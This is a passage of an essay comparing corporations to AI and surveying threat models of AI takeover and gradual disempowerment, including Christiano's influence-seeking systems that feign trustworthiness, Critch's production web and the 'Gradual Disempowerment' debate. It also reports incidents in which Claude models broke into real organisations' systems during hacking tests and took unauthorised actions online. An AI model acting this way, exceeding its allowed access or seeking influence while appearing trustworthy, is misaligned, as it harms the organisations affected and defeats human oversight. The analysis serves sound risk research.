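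Chiang asked why Facebook offered no paid version without advertisements, and answered that it didn't want to. Since November 2023 the company has sold one in the European Union, after courts and regulators there rejected its legal grounds for using people's data. In 2025 the European Commission fined it €200 million because users who would not pay still had to accept full tracking. Facebook did not change on its own, which is what Chiang's account predicts, but a government could still make it change.

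Chiang ends the essay by explaining why technology billionaires fear AI. He rejected the theory that they are trying to distract people from their own conduct, because Mark Zuckerberg would then be the loudest, and he was rather complacent. Chiang thought the fear was probably genuine. In his view, people who had stopped at nothing to win assumed that a superintelligence would behave as they had, and so they created "a devil in their own image". In an interview with the journalist Ezra Klein, which *Ted Chiang* excerpts, he later said that most fears of technology are really fears of how capitalism will use it. He asked how much anyone would worry about AI if the whole world were run like Denmark. That is a good reply to somebody who is afraid of losing a job, but it does not address the strawberry machine, which would still be dangerous in a world run like Denmark.

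Boing Boing (2017) attributed the projection theory to Stross too, but his talk doesn't go that far. He calls Musk's alarm "mirror-blind", yet he uses the history of companies mainly to predict how AI will behave. The likeness gives him a reason to worry about computers, while Chiang uses it to criticize companies themselves.

### Stars and power stations

In his January 2018 reply on Slate Star Codex, Alexander partly accepted the comparison. Evolution selects relentlessly for reproduction, politics for winning elections and capitalism for money, and he expected a superintelligence to be similarly relentless. He wrote that Facebook "knows" that people value friendships away from the screen, because it consists of people who know this, but that it has no incentive to act on the knowledge.

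He did not accept that the resemblance between corporations and artificial intelligence means artificial intelligence is safe. A fusion power plant would resemble a star in many ways, but nobody concludes that stars are the *real* fusion plants and that engineers will therefore never build one.

If anything, the likeness between companies and AI counts against Chiang's argument. He found it hard to believe that an AI could be brilliant and never reconsider its goal. But by his own account, companies are very good at getting what they pursue and don't reconsider their goals, because nothing rewards them for doing so. If this can happen to an organisation made up entirely of people capable of insight, it can also happen to a machine, which will learn whatever its training rewards.

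Alexander criticized the claim about projection just as harshly. As a psychiatrist, he had seen amateurs tell a patient that she must secretly hate her children because she feared that her husband did. The husband turned out to be abusing them. Alexander argued that anyone who looks for resemblances will find them. By the same reasoning, one could say that Watson and Crick imagined a molecule with two intertwined strands because they worked closely together. He also pointed out that the fear of AI came from Bostrom at Oxford and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, and that people like Stephen Hawking took it up before Silicon Valley's tycoons did.

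An older example is *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), in which the mathematician Norbert Wiener expressed both Musk's fear and Stross's theory. He warned that a machine might carry out its instructions in ways its makers never wanted, and wrote on almost the same page that an organisation which uses people as cogs is also a machine.

Several of Alexander's readers thought he had missed the point. One called komponisto wrote that Chiang's argument was about capitalism and used the billionaires' fears only to describe it. Another, danielsodash, suggested worrying about both. They were right about the emphasis, since most of the essay concerns companies like Uber, Facebook and Google. But Chiang also wrote that sincere fears of AI need not reflect a real threat, and that nobody needs to worry about DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Nothing he says about companies supports these claims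 about AI. His one direct argument is that superintelligence is so poorly defined that it could take almost any form. A commenter named petealexharris countered that if there are a billion possible forms, it takes a lack of imagination to think that most of them would be safe to live with.

The most useful comment came from yodelyak, who thought that making companies behave better is part of making AI safe, because the organisations most likely to build a powerful AI are companies that care mainly about money.

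### What a company can't think of

Stross and Chiang call companies intelligent machines without asking how intelligent they are. In Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, Yudkowsky argues that this depends on whether people can divide up the task. Boeing designs far better airliners than any one of its engineers could, because each engineer can work on a separate part. But a company that needed to win a game of Go in 2010 could have done little better than send its best player. In 1999 Garry Kasparov won a chess game over the internet against more than 50,000 people, who voted on each of their moves.

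Yudkowsky thought that business strategy is more like Go than like designing an airliner. Companies often do things that their own employees can see are foolish, and their share price falls afterwards. They also rarely try to become smarter, and when they do, they tend to become more bureaucratic. *The UFAI among us*, a LessWrong post that also treats companies as AIs with human parts, adds that companies pass information down a hierarchy much better than up it. AISafety.info says companies come closest to what Bostrom calls collective superintelligence, in which many minds together do what none could do alone, but are only a limited example of it.

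Robert Miles, who makes educational videos about AI safety, used a simple model to show how little extra people help with a task that needs one good idea. In one version, idea quality follows a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. Each team member proposes one idea, and the team keeps the best. The best of two ideas scores about 111 on average, the best of a hundred about 150 and the best of a thousand about 165. To reach 200, the team would need roughly two million people.

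Even this overstates what a company can do, because someone has to recognise the best idea. A committee of human experts would probably have rejected a move that DeepMind's program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. One commentator took the move for a mistake, but it helped AlphaGo win the game.

Miles also thought that companies are fairly easy to control because they are slow. Adding staff lets a company do more at once, but it still can't react faster than the people in it. The idea of "slow AI" is therefore reassuring largely because of the slowness. Stross recognized this, and said that laws that work poorly on companies would work even worse on software that changes faster than any legislature can act.

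All these limits come from the people inside a company, so the company can get around them by using machines. DeepMind, itself a company, did this by building a program to play Go. Yudkowsky noticed another limit that replacing people with machines would remove. He could just about imagine a board of directors trapping itself into a decision that turned everyone into paperclips, but he noted that even a tobacco company is made up of people who don't want to become paperclips.

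### Companies need customers

On the discussion site MetaFilter, a reader of Stross's talk objected that a company has to respond to the world around it, while a paperclip maximizer responds only to its own count of paperclips. Customers are the most important part of that world. A car maker that wiped out all drivers would sell no cars, but the maximizer doesn't need anyone to want its paperclips.

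Companies need customers, which limits how far they can go but protects people less than it seems to. About a fifth of those who die on the world's roads are pedestrians, who may never have bought a car. Cigarettes kill up to half of the smokers who don't quit, and their makers have stayed profitable by finding new smokers. A company can lose any particular customer as long as it has enough others. Facebook's customers are advertisers, and it sells them its users' attention. Stross ended his talk by imagining an app that would turn mob violence into a game and reward players for joining in. He told the audience that the app's developer was a paperclip maximizer and that they were the paper.

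Even this weak protection would disappear in Alexander's closed loop of steel and mining robots, because no customer would be a person. An ordinary company becomes much more like a paperclip maximizer when it can sell to machines.

### Do companies maximise profit?

Economists have found that companies miss many chances to make money. Both comparisons assume instead that companies pursue it with great determination, as economists themselves usually assume. Nicholas Bloom and four colleagues arranged free management advice for a group of large Indian textile mills and compared them with similar mills that got very little. The advice was basic, such as recording why machines broke down and keeping track of the yarn in the storeroom. Productivity in the advised mills rose by 17% in the first year. The owners could have made these changes earlier, but many said they hadn't known about them or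 hadn't believed they would be profitable.

Ignorance explains less in rich countries. Stefano DellaVigna and Matthew Gentzkow found that most American supermarket and drugstore chains charge almost the same prices in all their shops, although they would earn more by charging less in poor areas and more in rich ones. Managers may also just want an easier life. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan found that when American states made hostile takeovers harder in the 1980s, the protected firms paid higher wages, closed fewer old plants, opened fewer new ones and became less profitable.

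The banks Krugman had in mind failed in a different way. According to a study by Lucian Bebchuk and two colleagues, the top five executives at Lehman Brothers took out about $1 billion in bonuses and share sales between 2000 and 2008, when the bank collapsed and the shareholders lost almost everything. The executives still held many shares and lost a great deal too, so it would be wrong to say they ruined the bank on purpose. But it's hard to describe Lehman as a machine protecting its own survival.

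This evidence fits poorly with the phrase "paperclip maximizer", but it is much less of a problem for Stross and Chiang's complaints. A company that is content with a decent profit will still dump waste in a river if the alternative would make it miss that profit. The difference between such a company and a true maximizer matters at the extreme, because a true maximizer never stops, and that is what destroyed the world in Musk's example.

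Automation could also bring companies closer to the theory. Software has no reason to avoid effort, and it can set a separate price for every shop. In Germany, Stephanie Assad and three colleagues studied petrol stations that had adopted pricing software. Where two stations competed only with each other, profit margins rose only after both had adopted it, apparently because the programs had learned that price wars are unprofitable.

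### States, markets and library catalogues

Thirteen years after Boudreaux complained that governments fit the description better, the Cambridge political scientist David Runciman (2023) gave a full answer. *The Handover* treats both states and companies as artificial agents that people built for their own safety and convenience and can no longer be sure of controlling. Runciman calls the transformation they brought about "the First Singularity", in which economic growth took off and life expectancy more than doubled. He also thinks that if the world ends in nuclear war or environmental ruin, states and companies will have caused it.

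He compares modern states and companies to robots, but not ancient Rome, because the modern kind can be copied. Denmark and South Korea have little in common, yet roughly the same design made both of them rich. Copying alone doesn't show much, since people can also copy a recipe. The stronger reason to take the comparison seriously is that a group can reach a decision that most of its members reject, as the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit have shown. Suppose that three directors will build a factory if there is enough demand and the site is safe:

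| | Enough demand? | Safe site? | Build? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First director | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second director | Yes | No | No |
| Third director | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the board votes on the two conditions, both pass and the company builds the factory, although two of the three directors think it shouldn't. No greedy individual in Krugman's sense has hijacked the company. In such a case it is reasonable to say the company decided, but the directors chose the voting rule and can change it.

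Runciman is wary of the idea that a group has a mind of its own, because people have regularly abused it to silence individuals. He also thinks that overlooking how states and companies differ from human beings risks excusing them for the choices they make. Until now states and companies have needed people, but AI may change that. His main warning is that they might then cooperate with thinking machines, and with one another, and leave people out. Kirkus Reviews summarizes the book's view as being that AI is unlikely to master the world without help from the corporations and governments that already hold so much power. This brings Stross's idea close to Alexander's, because a company that can use an AI no longer needs to resemble one.

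Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) reversed the comparison in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, published in *Science*. They agreed that AI resembles older human institutions, but they compared it to markets, bureaucracies and libraries, and denied that these are agents. A market price summarises what millions of buyers and sellers know, and a large AI model summarises what millions of people have written. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is drawing on thousands of earlier applicants. In their view, people find such systems hard to think about and so turn them into characters, as storytellers did with Hercules and Peter Rabbit.

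On this view Stross and Musk made the same mistake, one about companies and the other about computers. The paper usefully corrects the habit of asking what a market "wants". It also makes clear that a system can do harm without wanting anything, citing central banks that watched a few summary figures and missed the trouble building up in housing before 2008. But it says that large models are no more agents than library catalogues are, and that making them bigger won't change this. That claim is much less plausible now that developers have trained these models to use tools and carry out long tasks.

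### Reckless agents

Stross and Chiang both doubted in 2017 that independent AI was near. Stross saw little sign of self-directed machines and thought that hardly anyone outside a few university departments wanted them. He expected self-improving tools that nobody understands and that resemble a human mind no more than a Boeing 737 resembles a seagull. Chiang wrote that a robot able to walk into a kitchen and cook scrambled eggs was still a long way off. In 2026 AI agents order stock (including eggs, in the case of the agent that runs the Stockholm café), hire staff and set prices, and companies are competing to sell them.

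Other agents have done more serious damage. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed on 30 July that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests of their hacking skills. Infosecurity Magazine reported a fourth case in September. The models ran without their usual safeguards. Their instructions said they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup error had left them online. In its September assessment, Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done.

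This is close to what Chiang meant by a lack of insight. The models could break into a company's computers, and they did so without considering whether they should. Chiang thought that a machine without insight would fall short of human-level thought. Perhaps these models do, but that didn't protect the organisations they broke into. The models did have an excuse. A man who is told that a house is a film set, and is handed a crowbar, is less to blame for forcing the door than a burglar, at least until he notices that people live there. The excuse doesn't cover every case. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet after the testers had deliberately given it access.

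Chiang blamed the market for companies' lack of insight. Training may cause the same lack in AI models if it rewards them for finishing a task and seldom for stopping to question it. The incidents fit that explanation but don't prove it, since a model might also ignore warning signs because it is bad at telling a test from the real world.

Chiang hoped that companies would learn to see the consequences of what they do. Anthropic published its first account nine days after OpenAI disclosed a similar escape by its own models, and it later agreed to give the independent evaluator METR access to its transcripts and staff. A company that sells AI to businesses has commercial reasons to look careful, so these steps don't show that Anthropic would have done the same if it lost money by it. Anthropic also needed AI to search the transcripts. A search of 141,000 missed the fourth break-in, and the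 company then extended it to 481 million, far more than its employees could have read.

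## From the early visions to the production web and gradual disempowerment

Anthropic could search its transcripts only with the help of AI. *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes an imagined society with the same dependence, where people rely on machines to check other machines and slowly lose the ability to tell whether the checks work. Three later texts, the last from 2025, describe similar losses. These four texts are the nearest successors to the ascended economy.

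### Whimper and bang

Christiano begins by distinguishing goals that are easy to measure from goals that are not. A program that has to get Bob to vote for Alice can try many kinds of persuasion, measure the results, and keep whatever works. It has no such measure after each attempt if its task is to help Bob decide whether Alice would create the kind of society he wants. Machine learning improves by trial and error, so Christiano expected it to get better at persuading Bob much faster than at informing him.

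Crime figures can go wrong in the same way. If a town has 1,000 burglaries a year and residents report 600, the police can halve the reports by preventing half the burglaries, or by making the reporting form so tedious that half the victims who would have reported give up. People would probably notice the tedious form and get rid of it. Christiano expected such repairs to work for a while, until the tricks became too subtle for people to find unaided. People would then hand the job of finding them to machines that also pursue something easy to measure.

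Shareholders do no better, even though they own parts of ever more profitable companies. They try to use the money to change the world, but their advisers manipulate them into thinking they have succeeded. Alexander's argument about stockholders of last resort doesn't address this problem, because the profits do reach a person but that person achieves nothing with them.

Christiano called this "going out with a whimper". He thought it could turn into a sudden catastrophe if training also produced systems that seek influence. Such systems would score well in training, since being useful is a good way to gain influence. A test for trustworthiness would favour whichever systems were best at seeming trustworthy. They would behave well until a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack left people unable to recover from many failures at once. He also described a quieter ending, in which military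 leaders give an order and find that the machines ignore it.

All of this was supposed to happen if researchers failed at intent alignment, which means building AI that tries to do what its operators want.

### The production web

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, introduced the production web in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). "Multipolar" means that power is spread among many AI systems or their users. Critch wanted to show how humanity could die out without any single person or machine causing it.

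In Critch's story, technology companies start selling a "management assistant", a program that reads a firm's accounts and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers discover that it can direct their staff without them and even settle quarrels. It takes over one level of management after another, sometimes including the chief executive. Automation reaches managers before workers, as in the Stockholm café but unlike in Alexander's story.

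Firms that automate more of their decisions negotiate faster and close more deals. Their competitors fall behind and have to copy them. One company then builds a program that does engineering work, including improving the management software. Within a few years, most of these firms replace their remaining workers with software and robots. The workers leave with very generous retirement packages.

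The automated firms increasingly trade with one another, because dealing with human managers would slow them down. For example, if an order requires ten agreements, one after another, and automated firms settle each in two minutes, the order takes 20 minutes. If one of the ten suppliers has a human manager who needs two days to answer, it takes two days and 18 minutes. Firms in mining, construction, property and power, together with factories that can make almost anything, eventually form a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it.

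Outsiders can then no longer see what the firms are doing. Banks are too slow for the firms, so they switch to digital currencies and leave auditors no paper trail to follow. The courts can't help either, because under American antitrust law they look for harm to consumers, and consumers are getting excellent goods at very low prices. (Chiang had made the same complaint about Google, Facebook and Amazon.) Even the firms' own boards can't tell whether the companies are serving people or only appeasing them.

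By the time everyone is sure, the factories are well defended and people depend on them for their basic needs. The firms no longer have a reason to appease anybody, so less and less of what they do benefits people. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen run out, and people can no longer survive.

For most of this story, the production web sells huge quantities of goods to people, so it is not a closed loop, but it no longer needs anything from them. Alexander treated such a loop as an accident, since nobody would pay to create one. Critch's firms create most of one by choosing the partners that respond fastest, which can happen without any of them intending the result.

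Speed explains the last step, in which firms stop serving people, less well. A slow human manager holds up an order, but a customer can already buy from a website in seconds, so an automated firm has no reason to drop customers for being slow. It would drop them if they had nothing left that it wanted. In Critch's scenario, people get cheap goods and generous pensions, but he doesn't explain what happens to their savings, land or shares.

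Critch and his Berkeley colleague Stuart Russell retold the story in *TASRA* (2023) and changed some important details. In the 2021 version, each company aimed for something like maximum production, which few shareholders would ask for. In the new version, the software has learned its aims by copying human executives, and it pursues a mixture of profit, size, market share and status. The ending is also less certain. People might manage to shut the web down, but doing so would bring decades of hardship and perhaps famine.

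Critch and Russell compared the production web to an algal bloom, which lives on sunlight and seawater, needs nothing from people, and can still poison swimmers. They explained why people might be unable to switch the web off by describing ants that feed on acacia trees, lose the ability to digest anything else, and end up protecting the trees.

### A process that does not depend on any one company

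Critch told several versions of his story, rearranging the parts, but people lose control in all of them. In one version, companies automate their engineers before their managers. In another, banks automate to keep up and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the business and the stricter ones give way.

He calls this kind of development a robust agent-agnostic process. His example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one stops to look in a shop window, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and it hardly matters who is walking in front. It may be easier to keep one person away from the restaurant by changing the whole group's plan than by talking that person out of going.

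In the production web, competitive pressure to produce takes the place of the shared plan. If a regulator closes one reckless company, a competitor takes over its orders. Critch therefore recommended both building machines that strongly prefer not to displace people and reducing the pressure on everyone who builds or uses them.

His fastest version takes about two years and uses DAOs, the organizations that had caught Alexander's interest. The DAOs win people over by building up to 100,000 free houses a day and giving homeowners cars and yachts so that they won't call for regulation. Later, the DAOs cover the Earth with factories that each take six hours to assemble and then produce five more factories a day. If none ran out of materials, one factory would become about 60 million in ten days. Real factories take months or years to build, so this version needs much more future technology than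 the slow ones.

### Gradual disempowerment

Alexander and Critch were mainly interested in companies. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extended the argument to culture and the state. They apply the word "alignment" to institutions as well as machines, and an institution is aligned to the extent that it gives people what they want. People deliberately keep institutions aligned by voting, striking and boycotting, but Kulveit and colleagues think most of the alignment comes from institutions' dependence on people. They argue that this dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever lived without it.

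A government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers. It can't treat all of them badly for long, since they may stop working, refuse orders or overthrow it. If AI companies pay most of the taxes and machines do the policing, the government loses much of its reason to listen to its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues point to states that are funded by oil and depend less on their citizens. These states are reasonable evidence that the danger exists, but not that it is unavoidable. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil in 1969, and it has remained one.

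Kulveit and colleagues make a similar argument about culture. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an ideology that killed all its followers would die with them. AI systems could keep such an ideology going without human believers. They give a small early example of machines passing on a pattern with "Sydney", the moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users wrote about Sydney online, their posts ended up in the training data of later models, and even models from other companies can now take on the role with a few lines of prompting.

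"Gradual Disempowerment" distinguishes relative from absolute economic disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever while machines make a growing share of the decisions. Absolute disempowerment means people struggle to pay for food, land or energy because machines can use those resources more profitably.

The paper differs most from Alexander's essay in explaining how these losses combine. If workers lose their wages and the government supports them by taxing AI companies, that solves the economic problem but makes citizens depend on a government that no longer needs them. The companies can also spend some of their profits on lobbying for lower taxes and persuading the public that automation is good for it. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that repairing one institution can make society rely more on another that is weakening for the same reasons. They propose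 partial remedies, such as measuring AI's share of economic output and speeding up democratic procedures, but say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment.

### Old and new compared

| | Alexander | Christiano | Critch | Kulveit and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is replaced? | Workers, managers, investors and finally customers | People who make and check decisions | Managers and engineers, then nearly all workers | Workers, officials, soldiers, artists, even friends |
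| Who buys? | Other machine companies | People, whom companies manipulate | People at first, and more and more the other automated firms | People, with a shrinking share of the money |
| Who owns? | Machine funds | Human investors, who achieve little | Human boards remain, but lose control | People may keep shares, while some AIs in effect own themselves |
| What drives it? | Cost-cutting, and an accidental loop | Easily measured goals and influence-seeking systems | Competition to produce and trade faster | Competition in the economy, culture and politics |
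| Must an AI be misaligned? | Its goal of profit is enough | Yes | Only slightly, in Critch's view | It need not disobey anyone |
| How are people harmed? | The economy ignores them and might destroy them for profit | They lose influence, slowly or in a sudden collapse | Machines use up what they need to live | They lose influence, and perhaps the means to live |

In the newer texts, people are still customers, whereas Alexander removed them in a single step that he had trouble explaining. They go on buying, often very cheaply, which helps explain why they don't resist. The danger shifts from a loss of customers to a loss of bargaining power, which is easier to believe but harder to detect. An economy without human buyers would show up in the national accounts as a collapse in consumption, but the boards in Critch's story can't tell from anything they see whether they are still in charge.

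Land and Critch both describe a process that continues regardless of who carries it out. But Land says that the process is an intelligence with a purpose, and Critch deliberately avoids this claim. Critch grants that one could define such processes as agents, but he thinks this would cause more confusion than it is worth, and he puts quotation marks around the word "care" when he writes about competitive pressure. His argument requires only that the process grows, so the objection that a forest fire also grows without wanting to does not refute it.

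Like Stross and Chiang, the later writers see early signs of the problem in ordinary companies. Critch and Russell note that governments struggle to regulate the oil industry, which people built, and Kulveit and colleagues cite the tobacco industry's long campaign to influence laws and attitudes. They use these cases to show how an industry can escape control, but don't suggest that a tobacco company is already a kind of AI.

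### Who cited whom

Alexander is the only one of the four earlier writers whose influence the later texts document, and they do so only briefly. Critch credits him with the term "ascended economy", which Critch describes as a self-contained network of companies that runs without people and gradually disregards human values. The credit appears in a list of earlier work that Critch thought had looked at processes in the right way, but he doesn't say that the production web grew out of Alexander's idea.

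Critch also mentions Alexander's "Meditations on Moloch" (2014), an essay about systems that everyone hates but helps sustain. Several colleagues had thought of it when he described the production web to them. In the comments on his post, he said he had mentioned Moloch to signal that his story was about a bargaining failure. He also noticed a strong resemblance between his self-copying factories and Philip K. Dick's "Autofac".

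Kulveit and colleagues cite Alexander's essay twice, once to support the claim that some AI systems might in effect own themselves, and once in their survey of related work, for the idea that automated companies could form self-sufficient parts of the economy. However, they describe their own work as generalising two others, a 2018 paper by Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz on AI and incomes and a 2023 article on machine culture. They also cite Christiano and Critch, as well as Hanson's *Age of Em*, the book that had started Alexander on the subject.

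Christiano names none of the four writers in his essay, though he says that none of his concerns are new. Critch and Russell don't cite the four either, and trace the fear of advanced machines back to Samuel Butler's "Darwin among the Machines" (1863) and Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920). Critch certainly knew Alexander's essay by then, so a missing citation is poor evidence that a writer was unaware of a text.

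The same caution applies to Land, Stross and Chiang, because none of the four later texts cites them. Land may have had an indirect influence, since Alexander called his own essay "inspired by" him and also discussed him in "Meditations on Moloch". There is no similar evidence for Stross or Chiang. Kulveit and colleagues got the comparison of companies to machines from a 2021 conference paper by D. Leggett, who called corporations "machines that enforce a singleness of purpose".

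### Would loyal machines prevent it?

Christiano read Critch's story soon after it appeared and did not see why it had to end badly. In his view, a company with perfectly loyal AI would also automate everything, trade with other automated firms and produce as efficiently as it could. None of that would hurt its shareholders as long as they received the proceeds. He asked at what point the company would stop paying them, and why its AI chief executive wouldn't explain to the board where things were heading. If food and oxygen became scarce, an AI that served people should work as hard to secure them as it had to build factories.

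Critch answered by describing how a board could give up control without wanting to. At first, the AI meets the board regularly to check that its decisions are what the board wants. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to go ahead without meeting. The AI may warn that it will then follow the board's wishes less closely, but the board accepts this because its competitors are doing the same.

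For example, two such companies might each earn 10 if both hold the meetings. If only one stops, it earns 15 and the other earns 2. If both stop, each earns 6. Each company earns more by stopping, whatever the other does, so both stop and end up with 6 and less control than either board wanted. Critch thought the boards' real failure was not striking a bargain to keep the meetings.

He also objected to calling an AI simply aligned or misaligned, because he saw alignment as a matter of degree and thought very small gaps could add up. If the losses compound, a system that preserves 99.99% of what its owners want at each step has preserved practically nothing after a million steps. As with Alexander's layers of companies, the losses compound only if nobody corrects them along the way. In Critch's story, meetings served to correct them until competition eliminated the meetings.

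Christiano was not persuaded that this gap was small. To him, an AI that keeps its owners content from day to day while drifting further from what they really want was a central example of misalignment. Another participant suggested that the disagreement depended on how much effort it would take to check the AI and bring it back into line. By this test, the AI was nearly loyal to begin with if a few people could do this in a couple of days, but not if it took a large part of the effort that went into training it.

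They also disagreed about how fast ruthless investors would win. Christiano supposed that the average investor saves 99% of income and a more humane one saves 95%. By the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold, he estimated, the humane investor's share would have fallen by about half. If both earn the same return and reinvest those fractions of it, the loss is even smaller:

10,000^(95/99) ≈ 6,900

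By then, the humane investor's wealth has grown about 6,900-fold, and the share has fallen by only 31%. Christiano thought taxes and wars move wealth around much faster than this.

Critch replied that ruthlessness could spread because, if a faction in one country gets ahead by caring only about power, its rivals will copy it or invest in it. Christiano asked for a concrete case. He argued that Chinese and American makers of the same product have no reason to share their best methods with each other to raise total production, and that a firm that did so would lose money. Critch suggested that two monopolies might agree to charge each other less when both would gain. That is possible, but it looks like an ordinary deal between selfish firms, so it does little to show that machines focused on production would unite against their owners.

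The AI researcher Carl Shulman argued that the United States, its allies and China produce a large part of the world's output, and that they regulate companies and invade small countries for much less serious reasons than the prospect of extinction. He thought these powers were few enough to reach a bargain if their AI advisers told them honestly what was coming. Critch still saw at least a 10% chance of a race this century in which two or more cultures give up control of their technology until humanity dies out. By 2024 he saw a 50% chance that people would gradually cede control to AI and die out as a result, in a passage that Kulveit and colleagues quote.

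Christiano has the stronger argument about the story itself. The owners die at the end, and machines that could have prevented this but didn't were not serving them in any useful sense. But a company's board has to decide how much to spend on making its machines loyal, and Critch explains why competition might lead it to spend too little. Shulman accepted that competition is the main reason people would give unreliable machines so much freedom. Much of the remaining dispute was about where another researcher would do the most good. Christiano favoured work on making machines loyal, while Critch thought companies already had strong reasons to do that work and preferred research on bargaining and cooperation.

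### Objections to gradual disempowerment

Tom Davidson, a researcher at the institute Forethought, raised the same question in response to the 2025 paper. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he argued that the paper's most convincing scenarios either need misaligned AI or leave a small group of people in power. If machines do all the work and own nothing, all income goes to the people who own capital. If machines earn wages, governments can tax them. Most people might become powerless in such a world, but Davidson saw no reason why everyone would.

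Kulveit replied that owners keep up with a changing economy only if they own the right things. His paper gives the example of England's landed aristocrats, who were in a strong position when the industrial revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs. Property also depends on a state that protects it. Davidson pointed out that this is already true. Another participant answered on Kulveit's behalf that a worker who loses her savings can live on her wages, while a pensioner who loses her pension may starve.

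That participant added that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic went public in November 2026, but the Associated Press reported that it was worth about $1.75 trillion after the first day of trading, and most of the gains up to then had gone to people who could buy earlier.

Davidson found it hardest to believe that leaders would lose control. He argued that, with honest AI advisers, the few dozen people who run the most powerful governments and AI companies would see the danger coming, and that they are few enough to agree on a response. He guessed that a world in which alignment works but all humans still lose power is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

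Kulveit doubted that such people control their institutions as fully as Davidson assumed. The British tax authority still collects money in the King's name, although the King has almost no say in how the government spends it. One reader objected that British kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I was executed, James II was deposed, and later monarchs gave way partly because they remembered this. The history therefore supports Kulveit's claim that a title can outlast the power behind it, but it is weak evidence that the power can be lost without a fight.

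One of Kulveit's co-authors described a quieter way for leaders to lose, in which a ruler accepts a bargain that guarantees a hundred years of wealth and power and then leaves everything to an AI. Anyone who refused would have to compete with those who had accepted. A ruler could make this choice without bad advice, simply by not caring what happens after the hundred years.

On culture, Davidson argued that people with money will pay for books, films and companions that are good for them, and that others will imitate those who flourish. Kulveit answered that culture shapes what people want, so their money may not protect them. He claimed that anonymous social media accounts influence what Elon Musk thinks, despite having less than a ten-millionth of his wealth. Davidson replied that the ideas that were bad for Musk had generally reduced his power and influence, and noted that people would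 own the machines that produce the culture.

Davidson also argued that a slow problem leaves time to solve it, because people will understand it better once it begins and millions of fast AI systems could help them. That is a good reason not to settle every detail now, but people don't always solve slow problems promptly, as the long delay in phasing out leaded petrol showed.

Davidson then tried to make the best case for the paper and found it more convincing than he had expected. In his version, about 20 companies build leading AI models, and hundreds more adapt them for customers. The models do not seek power, but they are not entirely honest. People get ahead by letting the models pursue pointless projects of their own, and come to believe that this is harmless or even right. Most people choose models that play down the danger. Those who object use less AI, start fewer companies and own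 a shrinking share of the economy. This version depends on the models staying mildly misaligned. Davidson thought they might not, because AI systems good enough to help with alignment research would improve their successors.

Some critics doubted that the loss of control would be new. Even now, a majority of citizens in a democracy can't reliably make a particular company switch off a data centre, because the law protects the company too. Kulveit and colleagues never claimed that institutions satisfy people completely, but it will be hard to show that people are losing control without a measure of how much they have today. Another critic asked whether a peaceful handover to machines might be good from an impartial point of view. Land and Alexander had already disagreed about that, and evidence about how the economy works can't settle it.

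Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, made the sociological objection that the paper describes only feedback that makes matters worse (Jedlička 2026, *Why do we need social singularity?*). He thinks people would interpret what was happening to them, organise and fight back, which might stop, split or reverse the trend. They might do so even before the machines were capable of much, just as customers who expect a healthy bank to fail can ruin it by withdrawing their money. He uses the term "social singularity" for a social upheaval that the mere expectation of advanced AI sets off.

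Kulveit and colleagues expect resistance to fail because AI can strengthen the police, shape opinion and make strikes useless. Neither they nor Jedlička estimate how strong a protest movement would have to be, or how early it would have to start. Public expectations can also speed up AI development. Governments that expect a rival to build powerful AI may hurry to build it themselves, as the Allies did with the atomic bomb when they feared that Germany was ahead.
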